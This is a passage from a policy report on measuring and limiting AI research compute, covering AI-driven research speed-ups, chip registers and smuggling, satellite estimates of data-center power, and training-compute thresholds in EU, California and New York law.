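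In informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, employees similarly reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October, on average. METR treats these polls as very loose evidence. Even if the answers are accurate, they don't show how well labor replaces compute. If labor and compute have equal weights and experiment compute is fixed, 12 times the labor makes software progress about 3.5 times as fast with r = 0 and about 2.6 times as fast with r = −0.4. If software supplied half of past growth, overall progress would be 2.2 or 1.8 times as fast, and METR's estimate is compatible with either.

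Other evidence suggests smaller gains. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, uses standard economic models to infer that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The inference depends on a line of code being worth as much as before, and others at METR disagree with it. In METR's (2026) survey of technical workers, the median reported increase in the value of their work was by a factor of 1.4 to 2, while the median reported increase in speed was by a factor of 3.

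Experiments that compare work done with and without AI would be more reliable, but they have become hard to run. METR's first, in early 2025, found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20%. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they don't trust the results of the second. Many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small. It was also difficult to record the time spent on a task when one person had several agents working at once.

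### What agents can do without people

The speed-up METR describes comes mainly from AI helping people do research. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that the most important parts of model training still depend on people, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggest AI could soon make major autonomous contributions.

Standard tests don't show how close agents are to working alone. As Chan and colleagues point out, these tests mostly cover software engineering and largely leave out coming up with ideas and choosing among them. Some early evidence on choosing comes from an experiment they cite, in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks and sometimes beat human experts. A harder test would give agents a problem that people have recently solved, but whose solution is not yet published, and compare the two solutions. For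 now, agents seem to have eased the shortage of engineering labor more than the shortage of people who can recognize a good idea or a bad result.

### Indicators of a shift from people to compute

Several of the measures Chan and colleagues propose would show whether this remaining shortage is disappearing. The simplest is researcher headcount, which outsiders can partly estimate from public sources. If agents are replacing researchers, headcount should fall, or at least grow more slowly than the amount of research. But headcount lags, because an expanding company may keep hiring long after agents have taken over most of the tasks its staff used to do.

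Records of how researchers spend their time should change sooner than headcount, showing fewer hours writing code and more checking agents' work. Collecting these records takes more effort than counting employees, and Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organizations build time-tracking software to do it. The time categories would need to be defined carefully, since a researcher may be reading one agent's results while five others are running.

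A third measure is the share of a company's compute that research agents use. Growth in that share would be fairly direct evidence that agents are doing more of the work. But the measure could miss a large change. If a new model does the same research with half the compute, the company can double its supply of labor while the agents' share of compute stays the same.

The last is the capital share of research spending. With compute as the only form of capital, it is:

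capital share = research compute spending ÷ (research compute spending + research staff spending)

Replacing researchers with agents moves money from staff to compute, which raises compute's share of spending. Other changes can also raise that share, as in this hypothetical company, which starts with equal spending on staff and compute.

| Situation | Research staff | Experiment compute | Agent compute | Capital share |
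|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | $1.0 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.1 billion | 50% |
| Agents take on much more work | $1.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion | 80% |
| Experiments get larger | $1.0 billion | $3.9 billion | $0.1 billion | 80% |
| Agents take on more work and the company hires more people | $4.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion | 50% |

The capital share rises to 80% in the third row without any automation, and stays at 50% in the last row although the company spends twenty times as much on agents. Falling chip prices can also lower the share while agents do more. The share also becomes less sensitive to compute spending as it rises. Once compute accounts for 90% of spending, doubling compute spending raises the share only to about 95%. The capital share is therefore most useful alongside the distribution of compute, which separates compute used for agents from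 compute used for experiments. Chan and colleagues also recommend combining their measures. Because some of the figures are commercially sensitive, they suggest that companies report them to governments in confidence, perhaps for publication as industry-wide totals.

### What the companies have published

By Anthropic's own count, Claude "led" 26% of the company's R&D work in August 2026, on a scale developed by Epoch AI (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). AI leads a task when it completes most of it from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work. The scale describes who carries out a task, not how much the task matters, so the remaining human work could still determine the pace of progress.

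Bodkin and colleagues also list what OpenAI reports: its contributors' productivity, how quickly they run experiments, how much researchers use coding agents for different tasks, how often the agents succeed, and how often people have to intervene. OpenAI breaks down the success and intervention rates by estimated task length, which could show agents moving from short jobs to whole projects.

Outside checks have found problems with this kind of reporting. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report found that a staff survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no." The company now plans to have independent evaluators from several organizations monitor its figures, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. But according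 to Bodkin and colleagues, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level for any of these measures at which it would limit its research.

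## Chips and electricity as measures of total computing capacity

Research agents and experiments run on chips, and chips run on electricity, so a company's supply of either limits how much research its machines can do. Chips are the better measure of how much compute a company has, while electricity is more useful for locating that compute and checking whether the reported number of chips is plausible.

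### The chip supply chain

An AI chip begins as a disc of silicon. In a factory called a fab, a lithography machine uses light to print the circuits onto the disc, layer by layer. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest patterns. The Taiwanese company TSMC runs most of the fabs that use these machines to make AI chips, including the chips that Nvidia, Google and Amazon design. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that supplies the processor with data. A packaging plant then joins the processor and memory into a finished chip. Server makers such as Supermicro and Dell build the chips into racks, and cloud companies and AI developers install the racks in data centers.

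Heim and colleagues point out that very few firms can do some of the steps in making chips, and often a single firm dominates a step. The packaging plant is therefore a good place to count chips. Lithography comes too early in the process, because the machines run for years and also print chips for phones. Server sales come too late, because by then the chips have spread among server makers, resellers and cloud companies in many countries.

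A chip register could start at the packaging plant, where each chip would get an entry with its serial number, type, owner and address. Every sale would update the entry. To check a company's total, an inspector would visit a data center and compare a random sample of serial numbers with the register. It would be cheaper to have manufacturers report how many chips they sold and to whom, but those reports would not cover later resales.

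### Converting chips to H100-equivalents

To convert chips to H100-equivalents, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the operations each one can perform per second on 8-bit numbers, then divides by 1.979 × 10^15, the rate of one H100. Nvidia's data sheet gives double that rate, but that figure assumes a shortcut that most work can't use. On this scale, a Huawei Ascend 910C counts as about 0.76 H100s and an Nvidia B200 as about 2.5.

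Even the initial chip count can be ambiguous. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 chips, so a report of 50,000 GB200s could refer to 50,000 or 100,000 B200s. Epoch AI finds that such reports usually refer to the smaller number.

The conversion also depends on the number format. As far as Epoch AI knows, most of the largest training runs use 8-bit numbers, but inference is more likely to use 4-bit numbers. A B200 processes 4-bit numbers about twice as fast as 8-bit ones, while an H100 gains no speed because it has no circuits for them. For 4-bit work, a B200 is therefore worth about five H100s instead of 2.5. If a rule set the limit in 8-bit operations, a company could stay within it and still gain capacity by choosing chips that are especially fast at 4-bit work.

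Operations per second also leave out memory and networking. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which uses the same 8-bit definition, cautions against relying on operations per second alone. When a model writes text, the chip repeatedly reads the model's internal numbers from memory, so slow memory can leave the processor idle. Large training runs spread a model over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow connections can also leave processors idle.

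Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* compares a system of 384 Huawei chips with an Nvidia rack of 72. Dividing each system's totals by its number of chips gives a Huawei chip about 0.31 times the operations per second of an Nvidia chip, 0.39 times the memory speed and 0.68 times the memory size. No single figure suits every kind of work. A rule could count each chip at the highest of several ratings, but that would overstate the capacity of companies that don't use the chip's strongest feature.

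### Export controls and location checks

The main chip rules now in force restrict who can buy chips, not how many a company can hold. The United States has required export licenses for the highest-performance chips since 2022, according to the *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) by C4ADS, a nonprofit that traces illicit trade. The government refuses licenses for China by default, with some exceptions. It still allows sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The H200 is one generation older than Blackwell, the family that includes the B200.

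Congress may soon tighten these rules. On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott approved attaching three bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. None of the three was law as of December 4. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are.

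The Chip Security Act lists several ways to check where chips are, including inspections, statements from companies and location signals from the chips. For example, a server at a known location can time a chip's reply to a message. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 4 milliseconds of the server sending the message, the chip is at most 600 kilometers away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster than light. The chip also needs a secret key that only it can use, or a different device near the server could answer in its place.

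The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalls Nvidia's representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this account, and Foster says its representatives put nothing in writing.

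*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement and would choose among the methods. It could settle for "periodic" inspections, which might give a company time to move chips before the inspectors arrive. Rehman recommends random or very short-notice visits, as in nuclear inspections.

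The bill has a more basic limitation for pacing, because the requirement that Rehman quotes covers only chips exported to a foreign country or transferred within one. It would not count the chips that an American AI company keeps in the United States, where many of the largest data centers are. A domestic limit would need its own register, although the same location technology could support it.

### Evidence from smuggled chips

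Export controls are the best available test of how well governments can keep track of chips. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, a C4ADS report, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace three likely routes to China:

- Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts, and the sellers were companies without the relevant credentials.
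- Traders sent 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.
- Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. It has a complicated ownership structure, and some of its ultimate owners may have ties to China.

The purchases and shipments on the first two routes total only about $15 million. Kondi considers the findings almost certainly an undercount, because they include only chips that the records name explicitly. In March 2026, US prosecutors announced the arrest of Supermicro cofounder Yih-Shyan Liaw over a far larger alleged scheme, worth $2.5 billion, to send servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, Fortune (2026) reports. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, the accused allegedly faked documents and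 used dummy equipment to pass audits. An inspector who tested a random sample of servers would have had a better chance of catching the alleged fraud than one who only counted them.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates total chip smuggling, including undetected cases. It starts with allegations from indictments and news reports, which cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Allegations about Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost nine-tenths of that figure. Epoch AI then lowers the figure to allow for false or overstated claims and raises it to allow for undetected cases. Its central guess is that about 25% of smuggling is detected, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

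A second method multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. It gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 530,000 from the first method. Epoch AI combines the two into a median estimate of 660,000, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median is about a third of China's compute but only 3% of the world's.

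Some cases appear in both methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem. The same is true of agreement with earlier work. CNAS (2025), a think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024, close to Epoch AI's 169,000, but Epoch AI adapted its black-market calculation from CNAS's. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 also builds on the CNAS figure.

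The Megaspeed case shows how a register could help. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving roughly 50,000 unaccounted for. The gap doesn't prove that any chips went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows that none did. Still, comparing sales with a physical inventory gave investigators a specific discrepancy to pursue.

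Chinese companies also have legal ways around the restrictions. US rules generally allow them to rent chips in foreign data centers. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. According to Asia Times, the US subsidiary of a blacklisted Chinese server maker has also exported Nvidia's most advanced chips through a gap in the Entity List, the US list of restricted foreign organizations. A limit on each company's compute would therefore have to count both rented and owned chips, wherever they are.

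An American company trying to exceed a domestic limit could copy the smugglers' methods, buying chips through a front company and showing inspectors fake servers. But it would also need its own engineers to use the hidden chips and keep quiet about them.

### Estimating a data center's power

Smuggled chips can be hidden, but a data center running 100,000 of them is hard to conceal because it has to get rid of a great deal of heat. In an Nvidia rack of 72 chips, the processors use more than 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 kilowatts for a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The cooling equipment usually takes up so much space that it has to go on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it.

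Epoch AI looks for large cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation. Warehouses and factories rarely have all three. It then estimates the IT power, meaning the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, size and number of fans, using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. For example, one building at Google's site in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), which almost exactly matches the capacity implied by the water flow in a permit.

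In the United States, companies usually need an air quality permit for a data center's diesel generators, and the application lists the number of generators and the power each can supply. It may also include blueprints and plans for later buildings. Grid operators sometimes announce large new customers. Epoch AI compared six sources for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which put the total power of each building between 139 and 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

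Epoch AI calculates that about 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so its estimate for a 100 MW site would usually fall between about 71 and 140 MW. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it had misidentified the cooling system. Cooling equipment can also be hard to see. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

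### From megawatts to chips at Horinger

Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia shows how analysts estimate compute from power. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied satellite images of the campus for Epoch AI. Its three zones have nearly identical buildings, but those in the northern zone have too little cooling for many powerful AI chips. They excluded that zone, which left four completed buildings.

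The calculation goes roughly as follows:

1. The cooling equipment at the four buildings could support 286 MW of IT power.
2. About 76% of the racks in the area are in use, according to the figure that Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies. That reduces 286 MW to about 216 MW.
3. One building, which accounts for 46 MW of this, was not yet running. Blurred fan blades, water vapor and parked cars suggested that the other three were. This leaves 170 MW.
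4. Huawei's sales suggest which chips were available when each building opened. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and network, 170 MW can run about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs.
5. At 0.76 H100-equivalents each, the 910Cs supply nearly 80,000. The 910Bs bring the total to about 81,000.

The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, almost a fourfold range. This range is wider than the usual uncertainty about power alone because the estimate also depends on which chips are in the racks and how full the racks are. Cottier and Bye checked the estimate against Huawei's estimated sales of 907,000 910C chips by March 2026. The campus would have used about 11% of them, a share Cottier and Bye consider plausible.

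Cottier and Bye compare Horinger with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center by compute. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* also uses a company filing with exact chip numbers, which describes a first group of about 110,000 processors using 210 MW. A satellite image from shortly before it opened shows 121 cooling units that could support about 200 MW.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
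|---|---|---|
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Main chips | Huawei Ascend 910C | Nvidia B200 and B300 |
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| H100-equivalents per MW | about 480 | about 1,180 |

Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's power but 7% of its compute, because Colossus 2's Nvidia chips do about two and a half times as much work per watt. Sites within the United States also differ in compute per watt. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, first at 1,037 MW, ahead of Colossus 2. A limit set in megawatts would therefore restrict New Carlisle more than Colossus 2, although Colossus 2 has more compute.

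### Ways to escape each measure

Chip counts and power estimates have different weaknesses, so each can help to check the other.

| | Chips | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring | Exact with a register, but the conversion between types is open to dispute | Usually within a factor of 1.4 for a large site |
| Checking from outside | Needs sales records and access to buildings | Possible from images and permits without the company's help |
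| Evading | Front companies, early purchases, chips from unregistered fabs | More efficient chips, small sites, buildings with hidden cooling |

Better chips are the simplest way around a limit on power. If Horinger's owner could replace its chips with ones as efficient as those at Colossus 2, the owner could increase its compute by a factor of about 2.5 without using more power, hiding anything or breaking a rule. A limit in H100-equivalents would cover most of that increase, although it would need regular updates for new chips.

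On-site generation mainly hides a site's power use from checks that rely on the grid. SpaceX's AI division powered Colossus 2 quickly by installing gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, so records of the site's grid connection would have understated its power. But turbines are visible from above and need air quality permits. Backup generators are becoming a less reliable guide to a site's power use, because the largest new sites often have far less backup power than they use at their peak.

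Small sites are a bigger problem because those below 100 MW are harder to find. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI's database covered about 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. At Colossus 2's efficiency, ten sites of 10 MW each would hold about 118,000 H100-equivalents, more than Horinger. They would be a poor choice for one huge training run, which needs fast connections between its chips. But they could suit small experiments and research agents, since each copy of an agent needs only a small part of a data center and can work separately from the others.

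Companies could also stockpile chips before a limit takes effect. Chips in a warehouse use no power, so they don't show up in estimates of electricity use, and a register won't include them if it begins after the purchase. Cottier and Bye assume that Huawei's chips take four months to get from sale to use, which would mean that a large number are always in storage or transit, so a warehouse full of chips wouldn't necessarily look suspicious. Companies could also fill empty racks. Horinger has 76% of its racks in use, so it could hold almost a third more chips with no change to the outside of its buildings.

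A register that relies on Nvidia and TSMC would also miss chips made elsewhere. Huawei is the most important example, but its production is still small. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that it will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia. The main constraint on Huawei's production is currently high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as China produces for it in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Electricity is the better measure for these chips, because they use power and give off heat regardless of who made them.

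Using both measures makes evasion harder. Suppose sales records imply that a company has enough chips to use 1,000 MW, but its known data centers can supply only 700 MW. The company may have chips in storage, unreported sites or unreported resales, and an inspector can ask which. If the data centers can supply much more power than the chips would use, the company may have bought chips that nobody recorded. But with an error of up to 40% in each power estimate, this comparison would reveal only large discrepancies.

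### Capacity and its use

Neither measure shows whether a company uses its chips for customers or for research. A data center can switch from answering customers' questions to running experiments within the same day, using the same chips, cooling and grid connection. Satellite images can't distinguish these uses, though sensors or records inside the data center might. Power capacity also doesn't show how heavily the chips are used, since a site may use much less electricity than its maximum.

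It can also be unclear which company is using the chips. SpaceX owns the Colossus 2 data center, but Anthropic and the coding company Cursor also use it. Epoch AI warns that how tenants share a data center is often secret, so its *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates the compute each developer uses separately from the compute it owns.

A company can shift compute from other uses to research, so a limit on total capacity may reduce research compute by less than it reduces the total. The company in the earlier example spent 64% of its compute on research and 36% on customers and other uses. A rule that cut its total compute by 36% might not slow its research at all, because the whole cut could fall on that 36%. If the rule halved its total compute, research would have to fall from 64% of the original total to at most 50%, a drop of at least 22%. If the company kept the same division, research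 would fall by half. Giving up all its customers would cost the company the revenue that pays for chips, so few companies would go that far. But a company that expected better AI to bring in far more money later might give up a large part of its present sales.

The same problem applies to a freeze. If total compute stayed constant and the company raised its research share from 64% to 80%, its research compute would grow by a quarter without any new chips. Total capacity is therefore a reliable upper limit on research compute but a poor measure of it. The effect of a limit would be most predictable for companies that already use nearly all their compute for research, and least predictable for those with many customers.

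### AI-designed chips and faster construction

If AI systems begin to design much better chips, a limit set in megawatts will allow more computing with each new generation. A count of chips would be more reliable, because even an AI-designed chip has to be made in a fab. But the conversion to H100-equivalents relies on published specifications, and a company that uses its own design only in its own data centers may not publish any. Inspectors would then need to test the chips on tasks that resemble the company's actual work, since an AI system could tailor a chip to run one kind of model far faster than its general speed suggests.

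The larger danger for a register is a chip design that makes older factories competitive. Huawei lacks the most advanced manufacturing and plans to compensate by stacking circuits vertically, but Epoch AI doesn't expect the first of these AI chips until 2030. If AI systems solved the engineering problems sooner, more of the world's compute could come from factories outside the present controls. Those factories would still take time to build and equip, which would give outsiders some warning.

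Faster construction would shorten the warning that satellite images provide. Horinger's first AI building took about 20 months to go from cleared land to operation, while Colossus 2 had its first group of chips running in under eight months, partly because it used an existing building. Epoch AI reports that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a six-month-old estimate of the largest site would be about 45% too low. If AI-run construction cut the doubling time to three months, the same estimate would be 75% too low. Inspectors would then have to check far more often or require companies to report new capacity before switching it on.

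## Training runs and experiments: limits by size and by number

A company's total capacity doesn't show what it does with its chips, so several governments regulate one use of them, training large models. The EU, California and New York all use the amount of compute used to train a model to decide which developers have extra duties. None of these laws forbids a large training run, but a cap on the size of runs would need the same definitions and calculations.

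### Training-compute thresholds in law

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is among the most capable and poses a "systemic risk." According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that a model will reach it. The developer must also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than its compute suggests, and the Commission can apply these rules to a model below the threshold. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

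California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. *California SB 53* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI laws, requires anyone who trains a model above that threshold to publish a report when releasing it and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. Internal use matters here because a company may use a model for research long before customers see it.

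New York's RAISE Act originally covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The final version adopts California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the act's starting date as January 1, 2027.

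| | EU AI Act | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in operations | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

The EU threshold dates from 2023. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months. The European Commission says in *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* that the threshold is under review.

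### How developers calculate training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a simple approximation for language models in which every parameter takes part in every prediction:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate the adjustments. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU threshold but about an eighth of California's.

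The second method multiplies the number of chips by the running time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed it reaches. An H100 can perform 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second in the 16-bit format that the guidelines assume. At half that speed, 10,000 H100s would finish the example run in about 28 days. An inspector who knows how many chips a company used and for how long can therefore check a figure based on parameters and tokens. The guidelines accept an error of 30%. They also count every operation equally, so a developer can't lower the total by switching to less precise arithmetic.

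Deciding which operations count toward a model's total is harder. California's law includes reinforcement learning and other later training. The EU guidelines also include the compute used to generate private training data. If a company generates 100 sample answers and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. But the guidelines leave out safety tests, exploratory research and failed experiments with generated data. When a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, which is called distillation, the guidelines also leave out the training of the larger model.

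The guidelines exclude exploratory research because it improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans." If research agents run the experiments and apply the results themselves, it is unclear whether the exclusion still applies.

### Ability that a threshold misses

GPT-5 took less compute in its final training than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI was getting larger gains from the stages after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning. A cap on final training compute set between the two levels would have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. OpenAI probably used more total compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, since its projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI expected the next flagship model to need more training compute than GPT-4.5, so this case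 doesn't show that run size has stopped mattering.

Even when a law counts reinforcement learning, the number of operations can understate how much of it was done. Chips are idle more often while a model writes out its attempts, so a day of reinforcement learning may add far fewer operations than a day of pretraining on the same chips. Inference after training doesn't count toward the threshold either, so a developer can get better answers from the same model by letting it work longer on each problem, without raising the total.

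Instead of training one large model, a company could also train separate models for coding, mathematics and experiment design, each below the threshold, and let them exchange messages. The EU guidelines add up the compute of models whose parameters a developer merges, but that rule doesn't cover models that stay separate. An outside firm can also keep training an existing model, and under EU rules it becomes responsible as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

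A company could keep a very large model for its own use and sell a smaller model distilled from it. The EU law excludes models used for research before they reach the market, so the large model could be exempt. California's law would still cover it, because that law applies to anyone who trains a model above the threshold.

### How companies divide compute between experiments and final runs

Final training runs use a minority of research compute. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. They estimate 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies that published accounts before listing their shares. The rest went to running experiments, generating data and training models that the companies never released.

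The OpenAI estimate also helps explain why figures for its experiments differ so much. According to Epoch AI, news reports based on investor documents gave $3 billion for "training" compute in 2024 and $1 billion for "research" compute, with the research cost spread over several years. These figures match the one-third ratio that Whitfill and Wu used, but outsiders don't know how OpenAI separated the two categories. Epoch AI assumed the true research cost for the year was $2 billion and added it to the training cost to get $5 billion.

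It then estimated the cost of the final runs separately. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values near the middle of those ranges give roughly $400 million, most of the $500 million it estimated for the final runs of released models. If these estimates are right, most of the $3 billion that OpenAI called training went to something other than final runs.

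These shares measure spending, not operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending. The division may also have changed since the data were collected, because the field is growing so quickly. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

On the 2024 figures, a ban on final training runs would leave 90% of OpenAI's research compute in use. If OpenAI moved the other 10% to experiments, experiments would have about 11% more compute than before the ban.

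### Limiting the number, size or total compute of experiments

Suppose a company plans 100 experiments for next month, each using 10^21 operations, for a total of 10^23. A regulator could limit the number of experiments, the size of each one or their total compute. If the company wants to keep its chips busy, it might respond as follows.

| Rule | Experiments | Operations in each | Total operations |
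|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100 | 10^21 | 10^23 |
| At most 10 experiments | 10 | 10^22 | 10^23 |
| At most 10^20 operations in each | 1,000 | 10^20 | 10^23 |
| At most 10^22 operations in total | 10 | 10^21 | 10^22 |

The limit on number cuts the experiments by 90% but encourages the company to make each one ten times as large. The limit on size encourages the company to run more, smaller experiments. Only the limit on total compute reduces total computation. A regulator could get the same reduction by combining the other two limits, allowing 100 experiments of at most 10^20 operations each, but the company would have less freedom to choose the most useful mix of number and size.

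Limits on the number or size of experiments can slow research even when the chips stay in use. Many small experiments test more ideas than a few large ones, but their results may not hold for larger models. A limit on number would slow research more if agents produce far more promising ideas than a company can test, while a limit on size would slow it more if researchers can trust only tests near the scale of their largest models.

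The number of experiments is also the hardest of the three to define. An engineer can start one job that trains fifty small models with different settings, or change several things at once in a single large model. A company could have its agents bundle experiments to suit whichever definition the regulator chose. A size cap also needs a rule for linked runs, since a company could stop a run at the limit, save the model and continue training it as a new experiment. A limit on total compute avoids both problems, and regulators could include it in a wider cap on the company's research compute.

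### Compute behind past discoveries

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides the best evidence on what a size cap would prevent. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, Barnett added up the operations in the experiments that the original paper reported and, where possible, recorded the speed of the hardware. The table gives that speed as an equivalent number of H100s.

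| Innovation | What it does | Operations | Hardware in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Provides the basic design of current language models | 4 × 10^19 | 0.1 |
| ZeRO (2019) | Spreads the training of one model over many chips | Negligible | 50 |
| Sequence parallelism (2022) | Divides long texts among chips | Negligible | 350 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Produces the same results with less use of memory | 6 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
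| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 4 × 10^23 | Not known |

Half of the improvements took less than 10^21 operations, which eight H100s running at half their peak speed can do in about three days. Barnett calculates that capping compute at the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, or at eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the improvements. Multi-token prediction used the most compute, about 4% of the EU threshold of 10^25 operations, so capping each run at that threshold would not have prevented any of these experiments.

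A limit on operations and a limit on hardware would affect different discoveries. A quarter of the improvements took a negligible number of operations, but some of them needed hundreds of chips for a short time. Other research can run on a few chips for months. If a rule limits only operations or only hardware, a company can favor research that needs more of the other.

Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But the experiments are becoming larger. Excluding improvements that needed negligible compute, the number of operations needed to develop an improvement grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). If this trend continues, the median will reach 10^24 operations in 2028. A cap at that level might slow research noticeably and would still be 10 to 100 times below the largest training runs of 2025. Some of the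 growth may reflect the compute researchers had available rather than what they needed, and scarcity could push them toward methods that use less.

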